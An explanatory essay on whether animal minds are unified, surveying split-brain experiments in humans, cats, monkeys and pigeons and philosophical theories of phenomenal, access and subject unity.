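# Whether animal minds are unified: the evidence and the experiments that could decide

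## What it means for an animal's mind to be unified

To ask whether a non-human animal's mind is unified is to ask whether the animal has one mind, a partly divided mind, or several minds in one body. The question arises because parts of a nervous system can work somewhat independently. Most structures in a vertebrate's brain come in a left and a right copy, and much of an octopus's nervous system lies in its arms. Philosophers have argued about the unity of the human mind since Descartes. For animals there are also some seventy years of experiments, in which researchers have cut connections in the brain, tested one eye at a time, or recorded from a brain while one half of it slept.

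*Limits of intraocular and interocular transfer in pigeons* (Jiménez Ortega, Stoppa and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which a pigeon walks up an alley toward two pecking keys. A screen on its left, visible only to its left eye, shows one of two shapes. One shape means that the right key brings food, and the other means that the left key does. After long training, the pigeon usually chooses correctly. When the same shapes then appear on its right, where only its right eye can see them, its choices fall to about chance. Seven of eight birds failed in this way.

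The pigeons' failure does not by itself show that a pigeon has two minds, one behind each eye. The same birds also had trouble when the shapes moved from the front of their view to the side, so that a different part of the same eye's retina took over, and hardly anyone would count two minds behind a single eye. A failure of this kind can have a more ordinary cause, such as a memory formed in one visual pathway that another pathway cannot use. What we can infer about the pigeon's mind from its failure depends on which of several meanings of "unified" we use.

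### Four senses of unity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) lists ten senses of the phrase and does not claim that the list is complete. Four of these senses, or close variants, are the most relevant to animals.

Two experiences have *phenomenal unity* when the animal has them together, as parts of one overall experience. A rat drinking sugar water in a cold chamber might taste the sweetness and feel the cold as parts of a single experience. Or both experiences might occur without there being anything it is like to have them together. The rat could behave the same way either way.

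Two pieces of information have *access unity* when the animal can use them jointly to guide the same choice or action. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) describes an experiment in which rats put up with colder chambers in return for sweeter drinks. The rats' behaviour is evidence of access unity, because they must have combined information about temperature and taste before deciding.

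A subject is the one who has an experience. An animal has *unity of the subject* if all the experiences its nervous system produces belong to one subject. Birch and colleagues raise, but do not endorse, the possibilities that every bird is a pair of subjects in close cooperation and that an octopus has two or even nine perspectives on the world.

*Unity of action* is about the body. After a surgeon cuts the main connections between the halves of a cat's brain, the cat still walks to its food with all four legs heading the same way. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that split-brain animals look fairly normal until an experimenter tests each eye alone.

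That cat already has one of the four kinds of unity without another, since its actions are coordinated but it can't use information from one eye when it sees with the other. Access unity can also exist without any experience, because its definition doesn't require the information to be conscious. Whether experience can be unified when access fails is more contentious. Around 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed grids of letters at people, who felt that they had seen every letter but could name only about four before the rest faded. The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers drew on these experiments to argue that access has bottlenecks that experience may lack. If so, a creature could have a single rich experience and still be unable to use all of its contents in one task. Bayne later gave up this way of explaining split brains. One of his reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia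 of Philosophy, was that failures of access are the strongest behavioural evidence for failures of phenomenal unity. Discounting them would leave very little evidence that phenomenal unity ever fails.

How many subjects an animal contains is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how "subject" is defined. Bayne defends the *Unity Thesis*, which holds that all the experiences a subject has at a time are necessarily unified with each other. By "subject" he means an animal of some sort, so one pigeon is one subject whatever an experiment finds. If "subject" instead means whoever has the experience, an animal could contain one subject, several or none. This second meaning is more useful for asking how many there are, because the definition doesn't fix the answer in advance.

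### Having parts and working together

"Unified" also conflates two questions about how a mind is built, namely whether it has distinct parts and, if it does, whether they work together.

A mind can be unified because it has no parts, or because its parts work together to produce one course of action. Descartes meant the first. He wrote that when he considered his own mind, he could "not distinguish in myself any parts", and he inferred that the mind could not be material, because material things always have parts. Most people who call an animal's behaviour unified mean the second. For example, a dog may see a sausage and want it, but hold back because its owner has told it to wait. Its impulse to eat conflicts with its self-control, and then the dog does one thing. One could also imagine a much simpler animal in which perceiving food and being drawn to it are a single state, with no separate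 control that could hold it back. Both animals act as one, but only the dog has to integrate separate parts to do so.

So evidence on one question may not help answer the other. If damage to one brain region removes an animal's fear but spares its memory, that shows the mind has parts, but not whether those parts normally share information. Smooth behaviour is also ambiguous, because it could come from good communication between parts or from a mind without parts. Combining answers to these two questions with answers to a third, who has the experiences, gives five hypotheses.

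| Hypothesis | Distinct parts? | Subjects | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated mind | No | One | Mental abilities rise and fall together; none fails alone |
| Integrated mind | Yes | One | Abilities can fail separately, but a healthy animal combines what its parts carry |
| Partly unified mind | Yes | One, or no clear number | Some information is available throughout, while other information stays in one part |
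| Several subjects | Yes | Two or more | Each part perceives, learns and chooses by itself, and can conflict with another |
| No subject of the whole animal | Yes | None for the whole | Local processes account for the behaviour, with no point of view that takes in the whole |

The hypotheses predict some of the same results. A pigeon that fails with its second eye could have a partly unified mind, two subjects, or an integrated mind whose two eyes share most other things. It could also be a body run by local processes, without any subject. This last hypothesis differs from that of several subjects in whether the parts have their own points of view. An octopus contains several subjects if each arm feels and wants things, but none if the arms merely react and there is no central experience. An animal might also fit different hypotheses from one day to the next, or between waking and sleep.

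### The wiring between the two halves

Much of the evidence depends on a few facts of anatomy. The upper part of a vertebrate's brain consists of two *hemispheres*, left and right. Each hemisphere mostly handles touch and movement on the opposite side of the body, so the left hemisphere feels with and controls the right hand or paw. Bundles of fibres called *commissures* join matching areas of the two hemispheres. The largest by far in placental mammals is the *corpus callosum*, which has roughly 200 million fibres in people. The much smaller *anterior commissure* lies below its front end. Deeper structures also link the two sides, and operations on the hemispheres leave most of these links intact.

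The optic nerves meet at the *optic chiasm*, a crossing point under the brain. In cats, monkeys and people, only some of the fibres cross there, so each hemisphere receives signals from both eyes but only from the opposite half of the scene. Both hemispheres therefore still receive visual signals when one eye is covered. In birds, nearly all the fibres cross, so the left eye sends signals directly only to the right side of the brain.

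Birds also have no corpus callosum, which is why Birch and colleagues call them "natural split-brains". The label needs some care because birds do have an anterior commissure, and the pigeon's two main visual pathways each send fibres to both halves of the forebrain after the first crossing, as Jiménez Ortega and colleagues describe. Transfer between the eyes also depends on the task. In *Interocular transfer of simultaneous but not successive discriminations in the pigeon*, Green, Brecha and Gazzaniga (1978) found that the same birds transferred one kind of visual learning to the other eye but not another kind, which is hard to explain if the two halves cannot communicate. A more recent review, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, rejects the comparison with split-brain patients as overstated.

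Direct links between the hemispheres are extensive only in placental mammals. They are thinner in other mammals, thinner still in birds, and minimal in reptiles and fish, yet a fish acts as one animal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes this to suggest that a mind can owe part of its unity to loops that run outside the brain, where one half of the brain moves the body and the other half senses the result. Schechter and Bayne, who agree on little else about split brains, both resist this. They hold that the senses and muscles mark the edge of a mind, so a signal that leaves through a fin and returns through an eye has travelled between minds or between separate parts, without joining them. The argument also depends on unified behaviour being a sign of a unified mind, which the split-brain cat makes doubtful.

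### What happens when surgeons cut the human callosum

In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one human self into two. William McDougall, a later psychologist who believed in something like a soul, expected his own consciousness to stay whole. He asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his callosum if he ever became incurably ill, but this was never done. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter recounts this history in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018).

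Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to keep epileptic seizures from spreading. The first patients, around 1940, seemed barely changed, probably because some of the cuts were incomplete and because examiners let patients use both hands and look around freely. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen used a better method from Sperry's work on cats and monkeys. They presented a stimulus to only one hemisphere and asked for a response that one hemisphere mainly controls.

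In a typical experiment, the patient stares at a central point while a dollar sign flashes on the left and a question mark on the right. The dollar sign reaches only the right hemisphere, and the question mark only the left, which in most people produces speech. When asked what he saw, the patient says a question mark, but when asked to draw it with his left hand, eyes closed, he draws a dollar sign. If the experimenter then asks what he has just drawn, he says the question mark, and corrects himself only when he opens his eyes.

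This is a clear but partial failure of access unity. The patients' families find them much as before, and the agreed facts listed in *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) include a good deal of surviving integration. Most patients cannot tell whether two shapes match when one is on each side of the midline, but all those tested can report that something appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in view. They can also judge whether two line segments on opposite sides of the midline would meet if extended.

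Researchers disagree about how much unity survives the operation. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, studied two patients with a complete cut and found that it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. The patients' recognition was well above chance across the whole visual field, including on trials where they felt confident, but they could not compare stimuli across the midline. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious perceiver. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later paper in the same line of work, concluded more specifically that automatic integration fails after the operation, while deliberate integration is still possible.

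Other researchers suspect *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere picks up what the other has seen from small movements of the body. Patients have traced letters with a left finger on the back of the right hand, and a twitch of the eyes could pass on information less visibly. Newer patients also fit the textbook account better. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people with complete cuts. When an experimenter touched one woman's finger, she could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand 26 times out of 26. When she had to point to the matching spot on her other hand, she was right 4 times out of 30, which is no better than guessing. Many of the other bedside tests involved only a handful of trials, but this result is hard to dismiss. It suggests that only some patients show Pinto's pattern, and only on some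 tasks.

A fourth patient in the same group had kept about a centimetre of callosum at the back, and he passed every test. Surgeons had operated some six years earlier, so his brain had had time to reorganise around the remnant. This suggests that a thin connection can carry a lot if the brain has long enough to adapt to it, and a bird's brain has its whole life to adapt.

### Two subjects, one agent or one field

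Schechter thinks there are two subjects in at least several of the well-studied split-brain patients. She argues that each hemisphere supports conscious experiences that are unified with each other but not with those in the other hemisphere. So there are two perspectives, and since each also guides its own intentional actions, there are two thinkers. Information passes between them mostly by indirect routes such as cross-cueing. She still counts the patient as one person, because neither thinker can tell itself apart from the other and the two face the rest of society as one. These reasons depend on self-consciousness and human social life, so they give little help with a cat, where two thinkers would have nothing comparable to make them one.

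Pinto interprets a split-brain patient as one agent who receives badly integrated information, like someone watching a film with the sound out of sync. This fits the patients' ordinary lives well. Their responses in experiments are weaker evidence for it, because two subjects who had learned to coordinate could give the same answers.

Bayne has defended a single field of experience in two different ways. He and Chalmers earlier argued, as already described, that experience stays whole and only access breaks down. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008), he argued for a *switch model*, in which one stream of consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention does. Only one hemisphere is conscious at any moment, so experience is never divided. Part of his case rests on the Unity Thesis, which will not persuade anyone who sees split brains as an obvious counterexample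 to it. Experiments can test the model's prediction that when one hemisphere takes over, the other should lose consciousness. The philosopher Christopher Hill objects that attending to one spot on the left mainly weakens attention to nearby spots on the left, and weakens attention to the right side much less.

Partial unity is the position between one stream of consciousness and two. Suppose a patient sees TAX with the right hemisphere (E1) and ABLE with the left (E2), and also feels afraid (E3). Fear depends at least partly on deep structures that the surgeon leaves connected. On the partial-unity model, E1 and E2 are each unified with E3 but not with each other. Phenomenal unity is then not *transitive*, because one experience can be unified with a second, and the second with a third, without the first being unified with the third.

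Many philosophers find it impossible to imagine two streams of consciousness sharing an experience. Schechter herself has pointed out that two separate streams are no easier to imagine from the inside, so the objection would count equally against them. Her own objection is that if there are two subjects, a shared fear would be one experience belonging to both, whereas she thinks an experience's identity depends partly on who has it. Defenders of two streams can say instead that there are two fears, exactly alike, one in each stream. Bayne rejects that reply because he thinks one subject cannot have two experiences with the same content at the same time. This dispute is about how to count experiences, and it is hard to see which observation of a patient would settle it. Still, the view that the streams share some experiences fits the facts most easily. Giulio Tononi's *An information integration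 theory of consciousness* reaches a similar picture using a mathematical model, in which cutting the callosum leaves two strongly integrated systems and a third, much weaker one that spans both.

Schechter, Bayne and Pinto all co-wrote a review with de Haan and eight others, which concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether consciousness in a split brain is divided.

### Testing minds that cannot talk

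Animals cannot describe what they saw, rate their confidence, or follow an instruction to use the other hand. Researchers have to train them instead of instructing them, and reward a movement that takes the place of a spoken answer. They can then test whether an animal can use what it learned through one eye when it sees only through the other, or whether information that reaches one hemisphere can guide a limb controlled by the other. These tests give direct evidence about access and action. Drawing conclusions about experience requires a further premise, that information an animal cannot use together is probably not experienced together either. *How to Live in the Moment* notes that it is contested whether even the human findings show a division in experience itself.

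Speech is a less reliable guide than it looks, though. When a patient reports feeling unchanged, the words usually come from the left hemisphere, so if there are two subjects, only one has been heard. A monkey's responses don't all come from one hemisphere. Experimenters can also cut a monkey's optic chiasm along with the callosum, which no epileptic patient needs. Each eye then sends signals to only one hemisphere, so when one eye is patched, the hemisphere connected to the uncovered eye has to solve the problem by itself.

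## Theories of the undifferentiated, the integrated and the disunified animal mind

Psychologists had theories about how much structure an animal's mind has well before anyone tested a split-brain cat. One theory from the 1920s holds that simple minds are unified mainly because they have few distinct parts.

### Minds with few distinct parts

The theory of the undifferentiated mind comes from the developmental psychologist Heinz Werner's *Comparative Psychology of Mental Development*, first published in German in 1926. Werner called a mind *syncretic* when it fuses functions that an adult human would tell apart, such as perceiving a thing and being afraid of it. He called it *diffuse* when its parts have no clear boundaries, so that the whole responds where a more developed creature would use one part. An example is "mass activity", in which much of the body moves at once. He also wrote of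 "things of action", objects that a creature understands only as something to act on.

The psychologist Hans Volkelt described a spider that attacked flies caught in its web but did not treat a fly in its nest as prey. A human observer sees a fly in both places, but in Werner's terms, the spider may have no idea of a fly apart from the trembling web and the attack.

On this theory, functions separate from one another during development and at the same time come under a common organisation, so that a creature can use them together or one at a time. A mind can therefore acquire parts without losing its unity.

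An animal with an undifferentiated mind should behave rigidly. What it learns about an object in one situation should not carry over to another, and its perceiving, wanting and acting should strengthen or weaken together. The theory would be wrong about a species if a drug removed the animal's desire for food but not its ability to recognise food, or if the animal used a familiar object for a new purpose. But rigidity alone is weak evidence for the theory, because a mind with very distinct parts could also produce it. Volkelt's spider might ignore the fly in the nest because it has a separate module for attacking whatever shakes the web, and nothing else the spider perceives affects that module.

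It is less clear that the theory describes adult animals at all. Werner's chapter on "primitive worlds" covers animals, children, "primitive man" and schizophrenic patients, and his book describes them all in the same vocabulary. But "primitive" can mean early in an individual's life, early in evolution, or simple in organisation, and a creature can be one of these without being the others. An adult spider, for example, has completed its own development and has sense organs that no human has. The scale also placed non-Western peoples near children, which almost no psychologist would now defend. This placement is a reason to suspect that the scale measured difference from an educated European adult.

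The theory works better within a single species, because a kitten develops into a cat. It predicts that some abilities that vary together in the kitten will vary independently in the cat, and that the cat will still be better at combining them. For adults of different species, researchers have to find out case by case which abilities can vary independently, because they can't infer this from, for example, a spider's place on a scale that ends with humans.

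### Impulse and control

Sigmund Freud thought that at least some animals have minds with distinct parts. In *An Outline of Psycho-Analysis*, which he began in 1938 and left unfinished, he described the *id* as the source of inherited, instinctual demands, and the *ego* as the part that deals with the outside world, controls voluntary movement, and decides whether to satisfy a demand now, later or never. He supposed that this scheme also fits the higher animals that resemble people mentally, and called the distinction between ego and id "an unavoidable assumption". He added that animal psychology had not yet taken up the problem.

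Freud's claim is a version of the integrated-mind theory, in which one subject has at least two parts. He offered no animal evidence for it, but it can be tested. If it is right, an animal should sometimes want something and hold back, and damage to whatever restrains it should leave the wanting intact. Later researchers have run many tests of impulse against control.

A dog that leaves a sausage alone, however, may be controlling its hunger, or it may be more afraid of its owner than it is hungry. In the second case the stronger impulse wins, with no ego involved. Freud's distinction would gain support if the same capacity restrained quite different impulses, so that a dog that became worse at waiting for food also became worse at holding back from a fight. It would lose support if a separate mechanism restrained each impulse.

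Heinz Hartmann, a younger Viennese psychoanalyst, disagreed with Freud about where the ego and the id come from. Freud usually described the ego as a piece of the id that contact with the world had modified, which makes the id the older part. Hartmann argued in *Ego Psychology and the Problem of Adaptation* (1939) that neither exists at first and that both develop out of a common, undifferentiated source. In later papers he extended the idea to evolution and proposed that the human ego and the human id both grew out of animal instinct.

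An *instinct*, as Hartmann used the word, includes practical knowledge that directs the animal toward the right object and supplies the right movements. A human *drive* presses for satisfaction but doesn't show how to get it, so the ego has to work that out. (English translations of Freud blurred the contrast by using "instinct" for both.) For Hartmann, then, the id's poor grip on reality appeared along with the ego, when the abilities that an instinct holds together separated, and was not inherited from our animal ancestors. A lizard may therefore have no id, because in lizards these abilities never separated into an id and an ego.

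Freud and Hartmann therefore predict different results from the same injury. If a higher animal has an ego and an id, damage to its control should release urges that serve it badly. If its instincts are still whole, damage should disrupt wanting and competent action together, because there is no blind urge to release. Some instincts that look like good examples of Hartmann's view are hard to reconcile with it. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that a greylag goose rolling an egg back to its nest will finish the movement even when the egg has slipped away, though it stops making the small sideways corrections that keep an egg on course. Even this instinct therefore has at least two components, one of which can run without the other. This doesn't show that the goose has an ego, but it does make "undifferentiated" a poor description of the animal as a whole.

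### Whether there is a perceiver at all

Werner, Freud and Hartmann all assumed that an animal has a mind of some kind, but disagreed about its parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether that mind belongs to a subject at all. In *Animal Consciousness* (1995), he argued that consciousness requires a particular organisation of information, which people acquire and other species largely lack. He thought that without language, no process turns an animal's many separate discriminations into the perceptions of one perceiver. His examples included rabbits that seemed not to know with one eye what they had learned with the other, and snakes that seemed to use different senses to strike, track and swallow the same mouse.

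Dennett's reasons come from his theory of human consciousness, which the philosopher David Rosenthal sets out and criticises in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*. Suppose someone glimpses a long-haired woman without glasses, but a memory of another woman, who has short hair and glasses, interferes, and he ends up with a conscious experience of a short-haired woman in glasses. Dennett held that no fact settles whether he briefly experienced the long hair and then forgot it, or the memory interfered before he experienced anything. On his theory, many processes in the brain produce competing "drafts", and a draft becomes conscious by having the right effects on memory, action and especially speech. There are "no fixed facts about the stream of consciousness independent of particular probes".

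An animal cannot say what it sees. It can learn to press a button instead, but Dennett thought the press might be only a conditioned response to something unconscious. He concluded that animals probably have no conscious states, so his view is close to the hypothesis that there is no subject of the whole animal.

If the rabbit and the snake are typical, information in an animal should stay tied to the sense that picked it up and the action it normally serves. An animal without language that freely combined information from different senses to solve a new problem would be evidence against this. The rats that put up with cold in return for sweeter drinks already pose a problem for it. Dennett could reply that combining temperature and taste doesn't amount to perceiving anything. But then a rabbit that shared all information between its eyes would be no closer to being a perceiver either. The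 rabbit and the snake would therefore no longer support his conclusion, which would depend entirely on the theory of consciousness.

Rosenthal accepts Dennett's method of building a theory of consciousness from the human case and then seeing which animals it fits. He has two main objections to the theory itself. First, we detect conscious states through speech and other effects, but most conscious states have no effect on behaviour, and many are too brief to leave a memory. So an animal's silence is not evidence that it experiences nothing. Second, the theory treats unconscious drafts as not really mental, but Dennett's own account of belief and desire lets us explain people's behaviour by beliefs they sincerely deny having. Dennett acknowledged this conflict.

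In place of Dennett's theory, he defends the *higher-order-thought theory*, on which a mental state is conscious when one thinks that one is in it. He argues that animals can meet this requirement. A young animal has to learn which sights go with which sounds, and no single sense can represent that connection. He concludes that the animal must have simple thoughts about its own sensations, and that those thoughts make the sensations conscious.

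If this is right, animals come to have conscious perceptions as they connect their senses, which is nearly the reverse of what Dennett expected. I expect a puppy that hears its mother to look for her. On this account, it must link an auditory sensation with a visual one, but perhaps it only links the sound with its mother. The reply that an infant or animal can perceive things only through its sensations is not convincing, because perceiving something through a sensation does not require a thought about the sensation. Even if the argument works, it shows only that each sensation has its own higher-order thought, which does not guarantee that the animal has two sensations together.

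Rosenthal also suggests getting around Dennett's worry about trained responses by testing for *unconscious* perception and seeing where the test fails. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) worked with three macaques that had lost the main visual area of the left hemisphere to surgery. The monkeys had learned to touch the place where a stimulus appeared, or a separate spot to indicate that nothing had appeared. When the stimulus was on their blind side, they touched the "nothing" spot whenever they could. When the experimenters removed that option, the monkeys often touched the right place. They never chose "nothing" for stimuli on their good side, and Rosenthal infers that they saw those stimuli consciously.

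The monkeys could evidently use information from the blind side to point to a stimulus, but not to decide whether one was there, so access unity failed within a single animal. The inference that they saw consciously on the good side is weaker. Damage to the visual cortex may also weaken the signal, and a monkey could learn to choose "nothing" for any weak signal without being conscious of weak or strong signals. This objection fails only for someone who already accepts the higher-order theory, on which the cut-off for reporting a stimulus is also the cut-off for being conscious of it.

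### What a hesitating monkey needs

Other philosophers have tried to infer unity from animal behaviour without settling what consciousness is. Comstock and Bauer (2018), in *Getting It Together*, start from experiments on *metacognition*, the ability to think about one's own thoughts. In a test that John David Smith and colleagues gave to seven people and a rhesus monkey named Abel, a screen showed a box of lit pixels. Subjects had to press a key marked D if the box was dense (exactly 2,950 pixels) and one marked S otherwise. A right answer earned a reward, and a wrong one led to a time-out. A third key, marked "?", skipped the problem and brought a smaller but certain reward.

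Abel used the third key much as the people did, mostly when the box was hard to classify. Some researchers conclude that a monkey can know that it doesn't know. The philosopher Peter Carruthers explained the same behaviour using only beliefs and desires about the world. When the box is ambiguous, he proposed, the monkey has these six states:

1. a strong belief that if the pattern is dense, pressing D brings food
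2. a weak belief that the pattern is dense
3. a strong desire for food
4. a strong belief that if the pattern is sparse, pressing D brings a time-out
5. a weak belief that the pattern is sparse
6. a strong desire to avoid a time-out

The first three produce a weak desire to press D (7), and the other three produce a weak desire not to (8). Carruthers also postulated a gatekeeper, a mechanism that lets the stronger of two conflicting states through. When they are equally strong, neither gets through, so the monkey hesitates and presses the third key without having thought about its own mind.

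Comstock and Bauer agree with this explanation but think it lacks a premise. Carruthers states that the eight states exist, and that if they exist *and are unified in one animal*, the animal will press the question mark. To conclude that the animal will press it, Carruthers also needs the premise that the states are unified in that animal, which he never stated.

The states must belong to the same animal at roughly the same time, as two imaginary cases show. If one monkey has states 1 to 3 and another has states 4 to 6, all six exist but neither monkey is conflicted. If one monkey has states 1, 2, 3 and 6 now, and only states 4 and 5 four seconds later, it never has its reasons for and against pressing D at the same time. On their definition, a healthy animal's mental states are unified when it can access all the relevant contents for long enough to draw an inference from them or judge what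 to do. They add that a monkey thinking about its own thoughts would need joint access to those thoughts too, so the case for unity does not depend on whether animals have metacognition.

The argument is good, but it supports only part of their definition. Suppose that states 1 to 3 are in the left half of a monkey's brain and states 4 to 6 are in the right half, and that both halves send signals to a deep structure that selects movements. The two signals could cancel out there, and the monkey would hesitate even though neither half had access to what the other believed. This arrangement has access unity in a thin sense, because both pieces of information guide the same choice, but nothing in it can draw an inference from all six states. They answer a similar objection, that the right sequence of processing steps would be enough, by saying that the behaviour needs an integrated collection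 of states in a particular animal, but this only restates the claim in dispute.

The second premise also needs more than the eight states. None of them concerns the third key, so the monkey must also have learned that this key brings a small, safe reward. Once it has learned this, it may not need conflicting beliefs to choose the key. Monkeys train on this task for a long time, and Abel may have learned that the question mark brings the most reward for boxes of middling density, just as D does for dense ones. He would then need only one estimate of density and three learned values. Combining these into one choice still requires a modest kind of unity.

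An experimenter could test the third premise by sending evidence that a box is dense to one half of an animal's brain and evidence that it is sparse to the other. An animal with unified states should then choose the question mark more often. If each half instead presses its own key without hesitating, the premise is false for that animal.

The definition is less useful for counting minds. Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues linked the brains of three monkeys by computer, in a system they called a *Brainet*, so that the three jointly moved a virtual arm. Comstock and Bauer deny that this created a fourth mind, because the monkeys sat in separate rooms, did not know they were cooperating, and formed no new beliefs as a group. They may well be right, but the definition applies only to states within an individual animal, which already rules out a fourth mind. Because it takes the individual as given,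 we can't use it to determine whether a pigeon contains one subject or two.

Their moral argument responds to Carruthers, who once compared all animal experience to driving on autopilot, when a daydreaming driver steers well but is conscious of none of it. They assume for the sake of argument that Tononi's integrated information theory is correct and that consciousness increases with the amount of information a system integrates. A hesitating monkey must integrate a lot of information, so its consciousness is probably more complex than the sceptics allow. If moral worth roughly follows cognitive complexity, monkeys and similar animals have a higher moral standing than the sceptics grant them.

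Each of these steps is open to doubt. Nobody has measured how much information a monkey integrates while it hesitates over a key, and the definition requires only that information be accessible, whether or not the animal experiences anything. The link between complexity and moral worth is a separate assumption, and many people would say that a simple creature in pain matters as much as a clever one. Rosenthal goes further and argues that animals deserve ethical consideration whether or not any of their mental states are conscious.

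### Experience without unity

In *The Explanandum*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2023) holds that an animal could perhaps have experiences without the unity that Comstock and Bauer emphasise. He treats consciousness as a set of traits that evolved gradually and vary between species, and he distinguishes unity at a single moment from unity over time. He thinks the most basic kind of experience is *evaluative*, meaning that something feels good or bad. A mind with only a couple of such feelings has almost nothing to unify. Unity becomes interesting only when there are many experiences to organise, which evolution can do in more than one way.

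His evidence comes from split-brain patients, who seem to remain conscious after losing some of their unity, and from animals whose brain halves naturally exchange less information than ours do. He considers fish and reptiles better examples than birds, because the lower brain in birds is undivided and makes up a larger share of the whole. He warns against assuming that a less unified mind works badly. Split-brain surgery disrupts a brain that evolved to work as a whole, whereas an animal that has always had fairly separate halves may benefit from them, for example by searching for food with one and watching for predators with the other.

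Veit considers interocular transfer the most important test of unity at a moment, and suggests that an animal that fails it may have "distinct 'selves'" in some sense. On his view, some healthy animals should fail without being worse off, and unity should vary with a species' way of life. His view would be weakened if people always lost experience when they lost integration, or if every animal that showed good evidence of experience also shared information throughout its brain.

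*How to Live in the Moment* points out that Veit's evidence may show divided access without divided experience. It adds that studies of living patients and animals are the right kind of evidence for the question, but that they do not depend on the evolutionary reasoning Veit wants to put first.

Experience might still require unity even if a split-brain patient's experience is divided. If Schechter is right, the patient has two streams of consciousness, each of them unified, and a fish with two poorly connected halves might have two as well. Such cases would show that an animal's experiences need not all be unified, but not that a stream of consciousness can exist without any unity of its own. Veit needs the second claim if unity is to be a late addition to experience.

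The appeal to divided access also has a weakness, because one can use it against almost any evidence. According to Closer to Truth's *Bayne's Unified Multidimensional Consciousness*, Bayne treats schizophrenia, hypnosis and dissociative identity disorder the same way as split brains. In each case he grants that access fails but denies that experience is divided.

People may also be too confident that their own experience is normally unified. Someone absorbed in both driving and a philosophical problem can stop and check whether the sight of the road, the feel of the wheel and the thought all belong to one experience. They will seem to, but attending to all three at once may be what joined them, and most animals probably never make such a check.

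## Cutting the connections between the brain halves in cats and monkeys

The first epileptic patients to have the corpus callosum cut seemed barely changed, which left the function of the corpus callosum in doubt. In the early 1950s Roger Sperry and his student Ronald Myers began to study cats, because they could control which half of a cat's brain received a signal. They found that after the connections between the halves were cut, a cat could learn a task with one half and show no sign of having learned it when using the other.

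### Why the surgeon makes two cuts

Some fibres from each of a cat's eyes cross at the optic chiasm, so both hemispheres receive a picture even when one eye is covered. Cutting the chiasm down the middle severs these fibres, and each eye then sends signals directly only to the hemisphere on its own side. Those signals can still reach the other hemisphere through the corpus callosum. If a surgeon cuts only the callosum, each eye still supplies both hemispheres, so both can learn while one eye is covered. Both the chiasm and the callosum must be cut to confine what the cat learns through one eye to one hemisphere.

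LibreTexts' *Lateralization*, a textbook chapter, describes the four groups of cats that this reasoning calls for:

| Structures cut | Where one eye's signals go | Does the lesson transfer to the other eye? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both hemispheres directly | Yes |
| Optic chiasm | One hemisphere directly, the other through the callosum | Yes, except for the hardest lessons |
| Corpus callosum | Both hemispheres directly | Yes |
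| Both | One hemisphere | No |

*Studies on Visual Learning in Split-Brain Monkeys* (Trevarthen, 1962), a thesis written under Sperry, reviews Myers's experiments on cats. When Myers cut only the chiasm, most of what the cats learned with one eye transferred to the other. When he also cut the back third of the callosum, the transfer stopped. *Comparative commissure function* (1982) later reported clear transfer in intact cats and in cats with only the chiasm cut, on problems that showed the animal one stimulus at a time. Green and colleagues' pigeons had not transferred learning on such problems, so a cat's callosum apparently carries something that the connections in a pigeon's brain do not.

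Myers reached the chiasm by drilling through the roof of the cat's mouth. For Trevarthen's monkeys, the surgeon H. L. Arora removed a piece of skull about four centimetres by three, moved the left hemisphere aside a few millimetres, and made all the cuts under a microscope. The monkeys lost the outer edges of their vision because the crossing fibres had carried the signals for those areas. Most of the other ill effects disappeared within a week or two.

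A small bundle of uncut fibres can spoil the experiment. One of Trevarthen's monkeys still transferred patterns and colours after its first operation, and a second operation seven months later revealed about five square millimetres of intact callosum. Gazzaniga (1964), in *Cerebral mechanisms involved in ipsilateral eye-hand use in split-brain monkeys*, examined most of his animals' brains after death and found complete cuts in all but one of those, which had kept some crossing fibres from outside the centre of the retina.

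### Starting again with the second eye

Each cat wore a rubber mask over one eye and chose between two hinged doors by pushing one open with its nose or forehead. Each door had a different pattern, and only one pattern led to food. The cats at first chose correctly about half the time and improved until they rarely made a mistake. The experimenters then moved the mask to the other eye. Intact cats kept choosing correctly, but cats with both cuts had to learn the problem again.

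Sperry, Stamm and Miner (1956) compared each cat's full learning curves for the first and second eye. The two curves were remarkably alike, and the cats showed no *savings*, meaning that they learned no faster the second time. They weren't even quicker to attend to the relevant features. This suggests a deeper separation than a failure of recognition, because a cat that merely failed to recognise a pattern through the second eye might still have remembered to look at the patterns on the doors.

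In monkeys, cutting these connections only partly separates the sense of touch between the hemispheres. Glickstein and Sperry found that after a split-brain monkey learned with one hand which object was correct, it often had to relearn this with the other, but it kept its general routine of feeling and comparing the objects. In some cases the correct choice transferred too. Trevarthen attributes this to some touch fibres not crossing to the opposite side of the brain, so that each hemisphere receives signals from both hands.

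Later experiments by Myers and Sperry suggest that the second learning curve occurs because the second hemisphere has no memory of the task, not because the cat has a memory it cannot reach. They trained cats through one eye with the callosum intact and then removed the visual cortex on the trained side. The cats could still do the task with the other eye. They could also do it if the surgeon cut the callosum after training instead of before. The callosum must therefore have helped form a second memory while the cat was learning, and cutting it beforehand prevents that memory from forming.

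Intact cats, then, seem to store some lessons in both hemispheres, so part of the agreement between the hemispheres comes from earlier copying and could remain after the connection is cut. This doesn't mean that cats have two minds, any more than a person has two minds for remembering both the look and the sound of a word. Monkeys may copy less consistently. John Downer reported that they formed colour memories on both sides but usually kept pattern memories on the side that had received the signals, though other researchers found that patterns transferred well too.

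### Opposite lessons at the same time

Myers also taught split-brain cats one rule through one eye and then the opposite rule through the other. Sperry taught split-brain monkeys opposite rules too, but switched eyes every five or ten trials, and saw no sign of confusion. An animal could even sulk over a particular problem when using one eye but not when using the other.

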